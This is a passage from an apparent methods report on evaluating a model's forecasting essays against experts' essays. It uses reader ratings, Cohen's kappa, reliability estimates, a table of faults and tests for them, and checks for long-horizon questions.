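Readers should also estimate the probability the essay conveys, without seeing the writer's separate forecast. If the model forecasts 85% but readers typically take its essay to mean 65%, the essay sounds less confident than the forecast. The institute should make the same comparison for the experts, whose essays may have the same problem.

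These ratings mean little if readers can't agree on them. The share of identical answers is a poor measure of agreement. Suppose two readers each call 90% of essays "specific". They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so agreement on 85% of essays is barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

For ratings from 1 to 7, a weighted version counts near misses as partial agreement.

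A pilot with 20 or 30 essays should show which definitions need more work. Averaging ratings across more readers makes them more reliable. If the ratings of two individual readers correlate at 0.3, the average ratings of two groups of four should correlate at about 0.63. Readers may still disagree about insight for good reasons, since a point that is new to one specialist can be obvious to another.

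The sample of 200 questions is better suited to comparing the essays than to comparing the Brier scores. If the difference between the two essays' average ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions, the study can reliably detect an average difference of 0.3 points.

### Which test for which fault

| Suspected fault | Measurement | Result that would confirm it | Common false alarm |
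|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical hedging | Extremise single forecasts on new questions, with a coefficient chosen in advance | The Brier score improves, and by more for the model than for single experts | Comparing an average of model runs with one expert |
| Status quo bias | Count how often change happens, including the cases where it doesn't | Change happens more often than the model forecast | Looking only at upheavals that happened |
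| Verbal hedging | Compare the probability that readers take from the prose with how often the claims prove true | The claims are true more often than the prose suggests | A high count of words such as "may" and "probably" |
| Blandness | Blind ratings of specificity, supported by the subject-swap test | The model's essays score lower than experts' essays of the same length | Background explanation that the reader needs |
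| Homogeneity | Count the main points that appear in only one essay, in groups of equal size | The model's essays have fewer such points than the experts' | Essays that resemble each other because they answer the same question |
| Copying the consensus | Measure added information beyond the price on the day of the forecast | The forecasts track the price closely and add almost nothing to it | Forecasts near a price that is already close to 0% or 100% |
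| Reasons that don't determine the forecast | Change one important fact and run the model several times | The forecast hardly moves although its main reason no longer holds | A small but correct movement near 0% or 100% |

### When the outcome is decades away

Suppose one question is whether the state pension age will reach 75 by 2060. If the model's forecast is 20% and the experts' is 5%, nobody can tell yet whether the model is hedging or the experts are overconfident. Calibration, added information and status quo bias can't be measured until the outcomes are known. A good record on questions that resolve within a year is some evidence of skill, but that skill may not carry over to a forecast for 2060.

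Several of the other tests still work because they don't need an outcome. Readers can rate how specific the essays are, and the institute can count how many arguments appear in only one essay. The institute can also run consistency checks, or change a fact in the dossier and see whether the forecast moves.

The institute can also ask the model about earlier events that should change its long-term forecast. Suppose the model gives a 40% chance of a pension age of 75 by 2060 if parliament links the pension age to life expectancy by 2028, and 15% if it doesn't. With an overall forecast of 20%, these numbers imply a 20% chance of such a law. The institute can compare that with the model's direct forecast for the law, and score the direct forecast in 2028.
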